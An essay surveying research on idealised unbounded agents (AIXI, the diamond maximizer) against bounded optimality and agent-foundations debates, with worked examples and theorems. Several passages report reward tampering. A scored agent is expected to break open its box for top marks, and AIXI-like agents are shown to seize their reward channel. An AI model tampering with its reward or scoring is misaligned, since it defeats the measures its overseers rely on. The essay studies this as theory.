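Extra computing power never removes something that a solution needs, but leaving out part of the world can. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue on MIRI's website, a character defends calculations that assume there is no atmosphere. She argues that if a rocket that simply points its nose at the Moon misses even then, it will probably miss in the real world too. That is reasonable for rockets, but somebody who used the same assumption to study aeroplanes would conclude that they can't fly.

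### A goal nobody could program

Soares (2015), in *MIRI's Approach*, asks how we would program a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories, to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, had set the same problem a few months earlier. He chose diamond because it has a precise definition, so nobody could blame the difficulty on the complexity of human values.

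Soares first describes what brute force can do. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. A large enough computer could run a bounded version of AIXI, which uses programs up to some length as hypotheses about the box, and give the answers those programs predict will score best. Soares wrote that, in this sense, researchers already knew how to solve computer vision and language, although in 2015 they were far from solving language in practice. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the highest-scoring plan would probably be to open it and make it always give top marks.

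Nothing gives the computer a score for diamonds, so to compare plans it would have to look inside its hypotheses and count the diamonds in each predicted future. But each hypothesis is an arbitrary program that predicts the computer's sensory data. Even if the program contains a detailed model of the world, there is no general rule for finding the carbon atoms in it.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers several repairs. One is to make the agent's goal seeing pictures of diamonds through a webcam, but the agent can achieve this by having something hold pictures in front of the webcam. Another is to allow only hypotheses that simulate a universe of simple atoms. The programmers could store each carbon atom as the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it, and count as diamond each 6 whose list contains exactly four other 6s.

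This would work if the world consisted of such atoms. In our world, the agent would eventually see the results of quantum experiments, which none of its straightforward hypotheses could explain. The simplest remaining hypothesis would be that an enormous computer made of simple atoms was simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make more diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer, and would ignore the carbon in ours because nothing here fits its definition.

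One commenter on Soares's post suspected that AIXI created the puzzle. With unlimited computing power, an agent can replace its rough models with a single true one, and then it makes sense to ask what happens if that model contains no carbon atoms. A limited system would keep several models at different levels of detail and switch between them. Its designers would have to connect these models for the system to work, so they might solve the problem in the process.

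*Ontology identification problem* partly agrees. A realistic agent built to make diamonds would think about wings when designing aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. It could run into trouble as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, long before it discovered new physics. But when the article was written, nobody had proposed how to do probability theory with models at several levels, even with infinite computing power. The example shows that AIXI's theory covers the pursuit of reward but not goals about the world itself, a gap that would be easy to miss without a precise definition of AIXI.

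### Conditions and pitfalls

Unlimited computing power can create problems of its own, so researchers in this camp have added the condition that an unbounded algorithm should be a limit of bounded ones. Proof search meets this condition. A program that checks every possible proof in order of length will eventually find any proof that exists, so unlimited computing power only removes the wait. Solomonoff's prior also meets it, because it is the limit of the rising sums that approximate it. AIXI in its usual form does not, since it isn't limit computable, but the relaxed version that Leike and Hutter describe does.

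Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* suggests replacing an infinite machine with an absurdly large finite one where possible. Our universe might have room for 10¹⁰⁰ computations but not for 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, so neither machine could be built in practice. The finite one avoids some of the mathematical problems of infinity. AIXI*tl*, which limits program length and running time, is an example of a finite version.

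This condition is weaker than Simon's continuity principle, because it doesn't require a program partway along the series to behave much like the ideal.

Yudkowsky describes several ways the method can go wrong. The classic problem is that nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a failed test would expose can survive. He imagines a philosopher who writes about the "ideal goodness" of a chess move and represents it with a Greek letter. A programmer starts to implement this, writes the parts that display the board and read the opponent's moves, and only then finds that nobody has said how to compute ideal goodness. As a precaution, Yudkowsky asks for pseudocode that an impossibly large computer could run with no further instructions. This requirement would expose the philosopher's mistake, but it wouldn't catch a complete program that does the wrong thing.

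A worse mistake is to simplify away the part of the problem that was confusing. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the agent could check everything the successor would do by simulating it exactly. That solves the problem as stated, but it requires the agent to be larger than its successor, and the point was to understand how an agent could trust a successor at least as powerful as itself. Yudkowsky's remedy is to add the requirement that the agent approve the successor by reasoning about it in general terms, without predicting its exact actions. Researchers then studied agents that search without limit for proofs about their successors. They could not find a satisfactory solution even for these agents, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that the simplified problem still contained something confusing.

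The confusing part can also remain in a formula as an undefined term. AIXI's definition assumes that nothing in the world can damage the agent. To account for the chance that the agent drops an anvil on its own head, a theorist might add a term for "the expected utility of all effects on the agent's hardware". If nobody can say how to compute that term, the theorist has only named the missing part and no longer has an unbounded solution. According to Yudkowsky, one warning sign of both mistakes is that the paper is very easy to write.

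### The modest claim and the strong claim

People can accept that studying agents with unlimited computing power clarifies concepts and exposes gaps in our understanding, yet reject the stronger claim that very capable real systems will behave roughly as those agents do. These two claims are easy to confuse.

Most of the reasons in *Unbounded analysis* support the modest claim. It is easier to find out what is confusing about a problem in the simplest setting that still contains it. Exact definitions also help people argue productively. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward channel, nobody could reply that AIXI's formula meant something else. Some behaviour one might expect from advanced agents, such as reasoning about changes to their own code, was hard to demonstrate with the algorithms of the time, so theorists had to study it on paper.

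Yudkowsky gives one reason for starting with unlimited computing power that concerns how real systems will behave. He writes that greater cognitive power "may sometimes" bring an agent's behaviour closer to the ideal and further from the peculiarities of its algorithm. Early chess programs seemed to make odd moves that reflected how they worked, but modern ones seem to a human observer to just make good moves. Chess gives the claim only limited support, because a person who plays much worse than a program may be unable to see its peculiarities, and two programs can both make good moves without making the same ones.

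Shannon had already described how differently a perfect player would behave. Two players with unlimited intellects would draw colours and look at the board for a moment. Then one of them would resign, or they would agree to a draw. To such players, any winning position is as good as mate in one. Shannon's practical program has to distinguish easy wins from difficult ones because it may make a mistake before it wins. It plays better by taking that difficulty into account, although the difficulty makes no difference to a perfect player.

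In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) use unbounded agents more directly, to predict hazards in broad classes of future AI agents from those agents' mathematical structure. They compare this work with early studies of spaceflight, in which scientists used the laws of physics to work out what rockets could do before anyone could build them. They set aside the original AIXI because no computer could run it, and rely on finite versions. They cite a 2011 result by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take direct control of their reward signal.

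Such a result applies to any system with the structure it assumes, and nobody has to build the system first. But Ring and Orseau also found types of agent that wouldn't tamper with the signal. Hibbard later showed that an agent can avoid tampering if it starts with some knowledge of its environment and, instead of a reward, maximises a utility function defined over its own model of that environment. Both kinds of agent are extremely capable, so capability doesn't determine whether an agent will tamper with the signal. To apply either result to a trained network, we need evidence about what the network is trying to achieve, if anything.

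Another argument for the strong claim is that other agents can exploit anyone with inconsistent preferences, so capable systems will come under pressure to be consistent.

### How far the chess analogy goes

Deep Blue descended fairly directly from Shannon's ideal player. It searched the same tree but stopped early, estimated positions and skipped lines that couldn't affect its choice of move. Language models came from a separate tradition of work on neural networks and the statistics of text, not from AIXI. Their pretraining doesn't add up programs weighted by length or search through future actions. If they have an ancestor in Shannon's work, it is probably his study of how well people can guess the next letter of an English sentence, rather than his chess paper.

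Some programs are based directly on AIXI. Muehlhauser and Hibbard mention a 2011 program that approximates it by random sampling and can play Pac-Man and other simple games. They add that some experts doubted this was a fruitful route to human-level AI.

Soares did not expect anyone to build AIXI either. He wrote in 2015 that DeepMind was not trying to implement it, and that the purpose of a formal solution is to find the concepts a practical one will need. He also reported that DeepMind's founders saw the completion of Shane Legg's thesis as one of four signs that it was time to start work on general AI. Legg had worked with Hutter on how to solve any reinforcement learning problem in principle. So the theory may have encouraged people to build AI without giving them a method for doing it.

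Soares was less successful at guessing what builders would understand. In the comments, he imagined asking a programmer from the future, who knew how to build general AI, how it modelled the world at several levels. He strongly expected the programmer to explain how to set up such a system and to walk him through its discovery of general relativity. He also mentioned that the programmer might say it was "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time", which turned out to be much closer to the truth. People can train a network that does a job well without being able to say how it works, so a working system doesn't prove that anybody has overcome the confusion.

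This counts against the idea that builders must first solve a problem in principle, but not against Soares's main reason for wanting them to, which was safety. He first argues in his post that creating a powerful AI system without understanding why it works is dangerous, and he notes that researchers were already doing this with neural networks.

Defenders of the method can also point to probability theory, which has proved useful without anyone building a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Soares thought neural network researchers could have got quite far without probability theory, but would have lacked tools for finding out when their systems would fail. For example, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior $P(H)$ by other factors, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Anyone who knows this can check a system's prior for things it can never learn, even if the system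 only approximates Bayesian updating. Language model training also uses probability, since the loss that pretraining reduces is the negative logarithm of a probability.

I think this is the best argument for the modest claim, though it doesn't guarantee that AIXI will be as useful.

Soares's other historical cases, including Church and Turing on computation and Andrey Kolmogorov on probability, are also successes, and he doesn't say how many formal theories led nowhere. He also cites Judea Pearl and others, who he says replaced the hand-written rules of 1970s expert systems by formalizing reasoning under uncertainty. A critic in the comments replied that Pearl's methods had quickly taken over in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that hand-written systems had dominated most others until neural networks displaced them.

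*AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, proposes the theory of AIXI as the main paradigm for research on idealised agents. Its author wants to use the theory to state rigorously how AIXI supposedly fails as a bounded or embedded agent, and expects that many of these failings can be repaired within the theory or will never arise in practice.

From 2013 MIRI concentrated on this kind of theory, which it calls agent foundations, but it has since changed its priorities twice. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to new projects that involved much more engineering, and at the end of 2020 Soares wrote that these projects had largely failed. In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they saw more hope in an international agreement to halt progress towards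 AI smarter than humans. Neither change came from a test of unbounded analysis, although MIRI judged that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress compared with what was needed.

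## The case for building the limits in, and the case for starting from trained systems

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to solve problems for an agent with unlimited computing power first and add limits afterwards. Some critics object that limits shape intelligent behaviour too much to be left until the end, so they build limited time and memory into their ideal agents. Others doubt that any ideal agent is a good starting point, and would rather build a theory from the systems that training has produced.

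### Satisficing and bounded optimality

Herbert Simon disagreed with Friedman because people can't do the calculations that economists assume they do. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* says he opposed the view of economic man as a "lightning-quick calculator of costs and benefits". Simon called human rationality bounded because information about alternatives is costly and nobody can know all the consequences of a decision. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), began by quoting Alfred Marshall, who thought the study of man was the more important side of economics.

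Simon's best-known alternative to maximising is satisficing, which means searching only until an option reaches a preset aspiration level. Suppose a woman selling her house gets one offer a week, equally likely to be any amount from \$200,000 to \$300,000, and each week of waiting costs her \$2,000. If her aspiration level is $a$ dollars, one more offer will beat it by $(300{,}000 - a)^2/200{,}000$ on average, counting lower offers as zero. This average gain equals the cost of waiting when $a$ is \$280,000, so she should take the first offer of at least that much. If waiting cost only \$500 a week, she should hold out for \$290,000.

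Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that this kind of calculation adjusts the aspiration level but leaves the rest of the agent's design alone. They let the whole program vary. Take a machine $M$, the set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of all programs it can run, and a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ with a probability for each. Let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the average utility that results when program $l$ runs on $M$ in those environments. The environment doesn't pause while the program thinks, so slow thinking lowers this value. A bounded-optimal program is

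$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

A perfectly rational agent maximises the same kind of average, but it can use any possible rule for turning observations into actions, including rules that no machine could follow in time.

Russell and Subramanian's example is tournament chess on a personal computer. Shannon's full search would eventually find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ different programs, a number with some 20 million digits. At least one of them must have the best average result against a given group of grandmasters, though Russell and Subramanian don't identify which.

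A program could decide, before each move, which calculations are worth doing. The statistician I. J. Good proposed something like this in 1971, under the name type II rationality. But deciding what to calculate also takes time, and it can be harder than choosing the move. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by comparing complete programs, counting the time each one spends on such decisions.

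Cognitive scientists have applied the same idea to people. Tom Griffiths, writing for Edge, argues that probability theory and expected utility may be the wrong standard for judging human decisions. For example, a decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is useless if it takes too long. Griffiths and Falk Lieder call their method resource-rational analysis. The researcher specifies a problem, the procedures a mind could use to solve it, and the time and computation each procedure takes. The researcher then works out which procedure best balances good results against the resources it uses, and compares that procedure with what people do.

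Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two options and earns one point for each correct choice. Before choosing, she can imagine the outcome, which takes a second each time and points to the better option 70% of the time. Carrying out a choice takes 10 seconds. If she imagines the outcome once, she earns an average of 0.7 points every 11 seconds, or 0.064 a second. Imagining it three times and going with the majority makes her right 78% of the time but earns only 0.060 a second. She earns the most by acting on a single imagined outcome, even though she will be wrong in three choices out of ten. If carrying out a choice took 30 seconds, she would do better to imagine the outcome five times. An agent with unlimited computing power could imagine it as often as it liked without using up time, so it wouldn't help us predict her errors or how they change with the task.

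### When a faster machine needs a different program

Limits can also change which method is best. Suppose that a task worth 1 point arrives every 2 seconds and lapses unless the machine starts it at once. A full search takes 10 seconds and always gives the right answer, but four more tasks arrive and lapse while it runs, so it averages 0.1 points a second. A shortcut takes 1 second and is right 80% of the time, so it handles every task and averages 0.4 points a second.

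| Speed of machine | Time for full search (s) | Full search earns per second | Shortcut earns per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 4.9 | 2.04 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

On a machine 4.9 times faster, the shortcut is still the better program, and it earns no more than before because it was already keeping up with the tasks. At five times the original speed, the full search also keeps up and earns more than the shortcut. Mixing the two methods doesn't help on the slower machines, because each full search misses at least two tasks on which the shortcut would have earned 1.6 on average.

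Someone who used the unbounded agent to model the slower machines would get the score nearly right, 0.5 against 0.4, but would be wrong about the method and about every task on which the shortcut fails. They also wouldn't see the program gradually come to resemble the ideal as the machines improved. If tasks also began to arrive five times as often, that would cancel the faster machine's gain in speed, and the shortcut would do better again.

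Russell and Subramanian prove that when an agent has a choice of ready-made procedures and must act by a fixed deadline, the best program is the single best procedure that finishes in time. In their example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have quality scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a deadline of 8 seconds, the agent should run the 7-second procedure. If the deadline may instead fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, that program scores only 0.21 on average. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one scores 0.25, because an answer is usually ready when the time runs out.

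Limits on memory can even make cooperation possible where unbounded players would always defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play exactly 100 rounds. Unbounded players will defect in the last round, because no later round can reward cooperation. They can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Abraham Neyman's about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the players essentially cooperate, though the theorem doesn't show that real players will reach it.

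These examples support the view that limits are more than a small disturbance, but they don't show that every improvement in hardware calls for a new design. Russell and Subramanian expect designs to stay stable over fairly wide ranges of machine speed, unless the machine is so small that every change matters or so powerful that it can compute the perfect decision.

They also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant differences in speed. Let $V^*(l, M, n, \mathbf{E})$ be the worst result that program $l$ gets on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the same machine made $k$ times faster. The program meets the standard if there are fixed numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n$ above $n_0$,

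$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

In other words, the program is basically right and only needs a faster machine. In the earlier world with two buttons, each extra cycle quadruples the work for a planner that lists every possible history. If another planner finds equally good plans with work that grows only in proportion to the number of cycles, no fixed speedup $k$ will let the exhaustive planner keep up.

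One program can meet the looser standard without knowing its deadline. It runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, keeping the best answer so far in case it is interrupted. A program built for a deadline just under 8 seconds may use nearly all of that time, while the general program needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds to be sure of an equally good answer. A machine four times faster is always enough to make up the difference.

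Russell and Subramanian would not be satisfied with a program that needed an enormous $k$, and AIXI*tl* illustrates why. Its slowdown of about $2^l$ is constant once the program length $l$ is fixed, but it is about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000-bit programs.

### The machine, the costs and the search

A bounded-optimal program always exists for a finite machine, but it may be much harder to describe than the unbounded ideal. AIXI can be defined in two lines, whereas nobody can write down the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. Even if found, that program might be as hard to understand as a large neural network. Russell and Subramanian expect the details of such programs to be "rather arcane". They could prove optimality only for very simple agents, and they doubted the strict standard would be attainable for wider classes. Defenders of unbounded analysis can reasonably reply that an ideal we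 can define briefly but not run may still teach us more than an undiscovered program.

The definition also requires somebody to choose the machine and its environments, and the answer may depend heavily on what they choose. If tasks arrived every 10 seconds instead of every 2, the full search would win on the original machine, earning 0.1 a second against the shortcut's 0.08. A neural network fits the definition fairly well if we treat its architecture as the machine and its parameters as the program, but it is less clear what the environments are. They could be the text used in pretraining, the tasks used in reinforcement learning, or whatever users ask for later, and the best parameters for one of these may be poor for another.

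Researchers who study people face the same difficulty. If they revise their assumptions about how much time or effort thinking takes whenever a prediction fails, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal. The claim that someone is using her mind efficiently then has little content unless there is separate evidence for those assumptions, such as measurements of how long each mental step takes.

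Russell and Subramanian also prove a result about what learning can achieve. Suppose that, for each running time, a learning algorithm finds a procedure within $\epsilon$ of the best available, and that it measures the quality of each procedure to within $\epsilon_q$. The program assembled from these procedures will then, with high probability, fall short of the bounded optimum by at most

$$\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$$

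If the two errors are 0.03 and 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.05. But the theorem assumes that the learning algorithm has come close to the best procedure, and gradient descent may not.

Bounded optimality is still an idealisation of a trained network, because it includes the limits on computation but ignores how training found the program. It is probably a better first guess than AIXI about how a network behaves on tasks like those in its training. Training selects for programs that do well on those tasks, much as Friedman expected competition to leave firms that resemble profit-maximisers. Its advantage over AIXI is smaller on unfamiliar tasks, where training has not selected for any particular behaviour.

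### A theorem about agents that fail

Another way to allow for limits is to assume only that an agent succeeds reasonably often, without assuming anything about the machine, and ask what follows. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They consider a world with a finite number of states, where every state can be reached from every other. Each action leads from one state to another with some fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in, and it receives a goal such as reaching one state and then another. The number of steps in the goal is its depth, $n$. The agent's failure rate is at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

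They prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out how its world behaves. Suppose we want to know the probability $P$ that pressing a lever opens a door. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. If it starts by turning left, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times in the next 100 presses, and if it starts by turning right, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. A perfect agent turns whichever way is more likely to succeed. When $k$ is 0 it turns right, unless the door hardly ever opens, and when $k$ is 100 it turns left. If $P$ is 0.3, it switches from right to left at about $k = 30$ as we raise $k$, and dividing that number by 100 gives an estimate of $P$.

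An imperfect agent may choose the worse alternative when the two are nearly equal, so its switching point is less exact. But it can't choose a much worse one without exceeding its permitted failure rate. The estimate $\hat{P}$ therefore satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of one half, the largest possible errors are as follows.

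| Failure rate $\delta$ | Goals of depth 101 | Goals of depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.0071 |
| 0.2 | 0.079 | 0.0079 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.022 |

The theorem shows that even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one must have learned a good deal about its world, provided it can pursue long goals. This holds whatever the agent's computing power or training, and the agent doesn't have to obey any axioms of rational choice, which Richens and colleagues say current agents violate. Like the formula for the skier, the theorem shows how far a real system can be from the ideal before a conclusion about the ideal fails, and it gives the error in terms of quantities that people could in principle measure.

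The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the lever opens the door once in a thousand presses, goals of depth 101 allow an error of about 0.0045 even for a perfect agent. That is more than four times the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing useful about the event. There is also no guarantee for myopic agents, which pursue only what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal myopic agent's choices place no useful limit on any of these probabilities.

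They also trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they tested failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. Their procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with goal depth at about the rate the theorem gives. This suggests that the conclusion can hold when the assumptions fail, at least in a small world that the agent can fully observe.

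Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see everything. If $\delta$ is below one half, goals of depth $2n + 1$ give an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

With $P = 1/2$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $n = 100$, this is about 0.087. The proof needs the condition on $\delta$ because an agent that chooses between two alternatives by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing.

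The extension depends on odd features of the set-up. Cifuentes notes that the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent that can't observe this state may achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world. The agent also has unlimited time, so for the goals in the proof it can wander at random until it reaches the right place. Cifuentes warns that penalising slowness might make the theorem false. These theorems therefore leave out deadlines, which were important in Russell and Subramanian's examples.

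The original theorem also proves less than its title may suggest. It shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the world's probabilities, but Richens and colleagues note that this doesn't mean the agent uses that information to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, with meanings ranging from video generators to learned simulators, and adds that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. The theorem doesn't predict what an agent will try to do either, since the experimenter supplies the goals.

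### Momentum and fitness

Russell and Subramanian replace one ideal with another, but Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned the search for ideals itself in a 2018 essay. He contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a simple equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on the organism's whole body, all its genes and its environment. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, and he called the outlook of people who treat it more like momentum "realism about rationality."

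The only intelligent systems available as evidence, human minds and neural networks, are messy, which supports Ngo's view. In AIXI's formula, the weights on hypotheses are separate from the search for the best action, so a theorist can change one and keep the other. Nobody can divide a large language model so neatly, because the same parameters contribute to both its knowledge and its choices. Ngo conceded that people cope well with situations they didn't evolve for, which suggests that intelligence has some general structure. But he observed that animals can also thrive in new environments, and this doesn't make fitness easy to formalise.

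Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, objected that the contrast didn't separate the two sides, because he also thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum and still wanted a theory of it. Biologists study fitness even though nobody can write down an organism's fitness function, and Demski thought rationality researchers were looking for something like the theory of evolution.

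Exact theory is still possible in the fitness example. Suppose that one type of animal makes up 1% of a population and leaves 10% more offspring per generation than the other type. The ratio of the first type to the second then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, and the two become equally common after about 48 generations. A biologist making this prediction has to measure the 10% advantage and can't derive it from the animal's anatomy. Similarly, the theorem about world models takes the failure rate as given and doesn't explain it.

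Ngo accepted much of Demski's criticism in 2020 but restated his own objection. He distinguished studying how a thing functions from trying to find out what it fundamentally is. Early students of electricity, for example, learned a lot about voltage and current before anyone knew about electrons. Ngo now understood MIRI as trying to find out what intelligence is. He accepted that aim but doubted the method of considering intelligence without limit. Einstein had learned from thought experiments about extreme speeds, but Ngo thought it much less clear that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live forever or have infinitely many children. "Perfect fitness" doesn't seem to mean anything. Similarly, one creature can be more intelligent than another even if there is no such thing as perfect intelligence. Ngo suspected that the concept of intelligence stops making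 sense in the limit, where MIRI seemed to be studying it.

Ngo's objection is stronger than saying that unbounded agents are unrealistic. A frictionless plane is unrealistic too, but we know what it would be like. If Ngo is right, the idea of an unbounded agent isn't definite enough for theorists to approximate.

Demski partly agreed and had recently been working on ideas that moved away from perfect agents. But he thought Ngo had misread the research. In his view, its theorists had inherited the perfectly rational agent from Bayesian decision theory and were trying to break it down. His example was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. He saw it as an attempt to make rationality more bounded. He admitted that it still requires massive computing power, because the approach is to start with idealised rationality and "drag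 it down to Earth".

Ngo replied that this won't work if the starting point is incoherent, and that if AIXI isn't useful to study, AIXI*tl* probably isn't either. Demski didn't defend AIXI*tl*, which he compared to stuffing "an uncomputable peg into a computable hole". He thought logical induction was better because making it computable required solving new problems. Like Soares, he pointed to the usefulness of probability theory, which is a good reply to the suggestion that the whole tradition is incoherent.

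Another researcher in the discussion asked how precise a theory of rationality would have to be. Programmers can build a search engine without thinking about logic gates because the gates behave exactly as described. A rough theory supports only conclusions that follow from it in a few steps, such as the warning that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. This researcher expected any theory of rationality to be rough, and therefore of little help to people who build AI systems. Demski answered that an argument for safety needs only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and not an accurate model of everything. The researcher replied that these assumptions still have to be about the system people actually build. Demski accepted that they disagreed about whether a sufficiently precise theory was possible.

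### Can agent foundations make predictions?

Alex Altair resumed the argument in August 2025 with *Agent foundations*. Altair works on the theory of agents and spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems. He found it hard even to imagine how an experiment would be relevant. The powerful agents he wants to understand did not exist yet, and he thought they were too dangerous to build for an experiment. He also thought existing models did not show the phenomenon he was studying, though people would have to revisit that judgement as models improved. In his view, researchers already had enough information about agents and needed only to understand it.

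Altair's model for this kind of work was the theory of computation. He argued that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked it out if they had needed to, without first inventing the transistor. In the comments, two readers questioned his claim that Alan Turing had developed the theory to build better computers. One recalled from a biography that Turing had been trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics. Altair said he wasn't very confident of this claim. Whether agency is as easy to formalise as computation turned out to be matters more than the history, and the most detailed critical comment argued that computation may have been a lucky exception.

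The same anonymous critic asked why anyone should trust a theory of agents that doesn't describe the agents we already have. People are intelligent and pursue goals some of the time, and AI models are easy to test. If the theory applies to neither, it may not apply to the first powerful AI systems either, since they are also likely to be messy. Another commenter, aysja, defended pure thought with examples such as Einstein on simultaneity and Turing on computation, and noted that most experiments yield nothing useful either. The critic answered that scientists had then tested the successful ideas and discarded others. The critic seems right on this point, because we can't learn from past successes how to recognise a failure without a test.

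Altair replied that he had never meant to avoid all contact with reality. He constantly worried whether his assumptions matched the world, but after a little over three years of work he did not yet have a theory to test. This is a fair defence of a young research programme, but it also means the programme has not yet given any reason to expect trained systems to behave in a particular way.

Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test because it concerns extremely high energies. He thought agent foundations had the same problem because it studied idealised superintelligent systems. Altair rejected that description of the field. He wanted to know what agency is in general, and he hoped eventually to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

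Cole Wyeth, whose work with Hutter on AIXI appeared earlier, had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting data drawn from Solomonoff's distribution without extra training. He reported that they were, though he called the connection "very loose". His result at least begins to link idealised models to real systems, as Showell had asked, but it concerns prediction and not what a system will try to achieve.

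A reader commenting on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* (2026) complained that the field had not caught up with deep learning. The reader argued that if its mathematics applies to every agent, researchers should be able to use it to find out how Google's Gemini updates its beliefs, or which decision theory ChatGPT follows. Success would be interesting, the reader added, and so would a clear explanation of why the mathematics doesn't help.

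Another commenter replied that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists, and that current models may be a poor guide because AI systems could invent new kinds of AI. A third agreed that many kinds of superintelligence are possible, but expected the kind we get to depend heavily on what people are building now. If so, studying current trained systems is useful even to someone who cares only about much more powerful ones. The possibility of new kinds of AI weakens that inference, but it weakens any prediction based on one particular unbounded agent just as much.

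By then, Ngo had written in a comment on *Agent foundations* that his position had shifted "dramatically" and that he now endorsed something very close to the realism about rationality he had once criticised. He wanted researchers to treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more as they treat physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he explains that he thinks the principles of agency are "scale-free", so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment, and vice versa. He now expects general laws, but looks for evidence of them in markets and societies, whose members all have limited time and memory.

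## Whether there is one ideal for finite agents to approach

Ngo suspected that the concept of intelligence stops making sense in the limit, and AIXI is defined precisely enough to test this. A frictionless model works only if the limit exists and systems near it resemble it. For AIXI to be such a model of learning agents, more computing power should bring different agents closer to the same behaviour, and a finite agent's situation should differ from AIXI's only in degree.

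### How the reference machine decides what AIXI does

AIXI's hypotheses are programs for a universal computer, called its reference machine. Every universal computer can run a translation of every program, but the translation may be longer, and each extra bit halves a program's prior weight. Different reference machines therefore give AIXI different priors, and the definition of AIXI does not specify which one to use.

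The choice of reference machine hardly matters to Solomonoff's predictor in the long run. If a deterministic program generates the data, the predictor makes at most about as many errors as there are bits in the shortest such program. Switching to another reference machine lengthens that program by at most the length of a translator. A 100-bit translator therefore raises the limit on errors by about 100, or 0.01% of a million predictions. Theorists call this kind of result an invariance theorem. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such theorem is possible for AIXI.

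Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that an agent earns 0.1 a step by standing still. Its prior gives 95% to the hypothesis that any other act ends all reward forever. The other 5% goes to worlds where moving might pay better. Since no world pays more than 1 a step, trying something else is worth at most

$$0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$$

a step, so the agent stands still. While it does, both kinds of hypothesis predict exactly the same observations and rewards. Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor, and after a million steps the agent still gives 95% to the idea that moving is fatal. Unlimited computing power is no help, because the agent has already worked out everything that follows from its data. What it lacks is an observation that it could only get by moving.

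A predictor can't get stuck like this, because it sees the next bit regardless of what it guessed. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn what other policies would have achieved.

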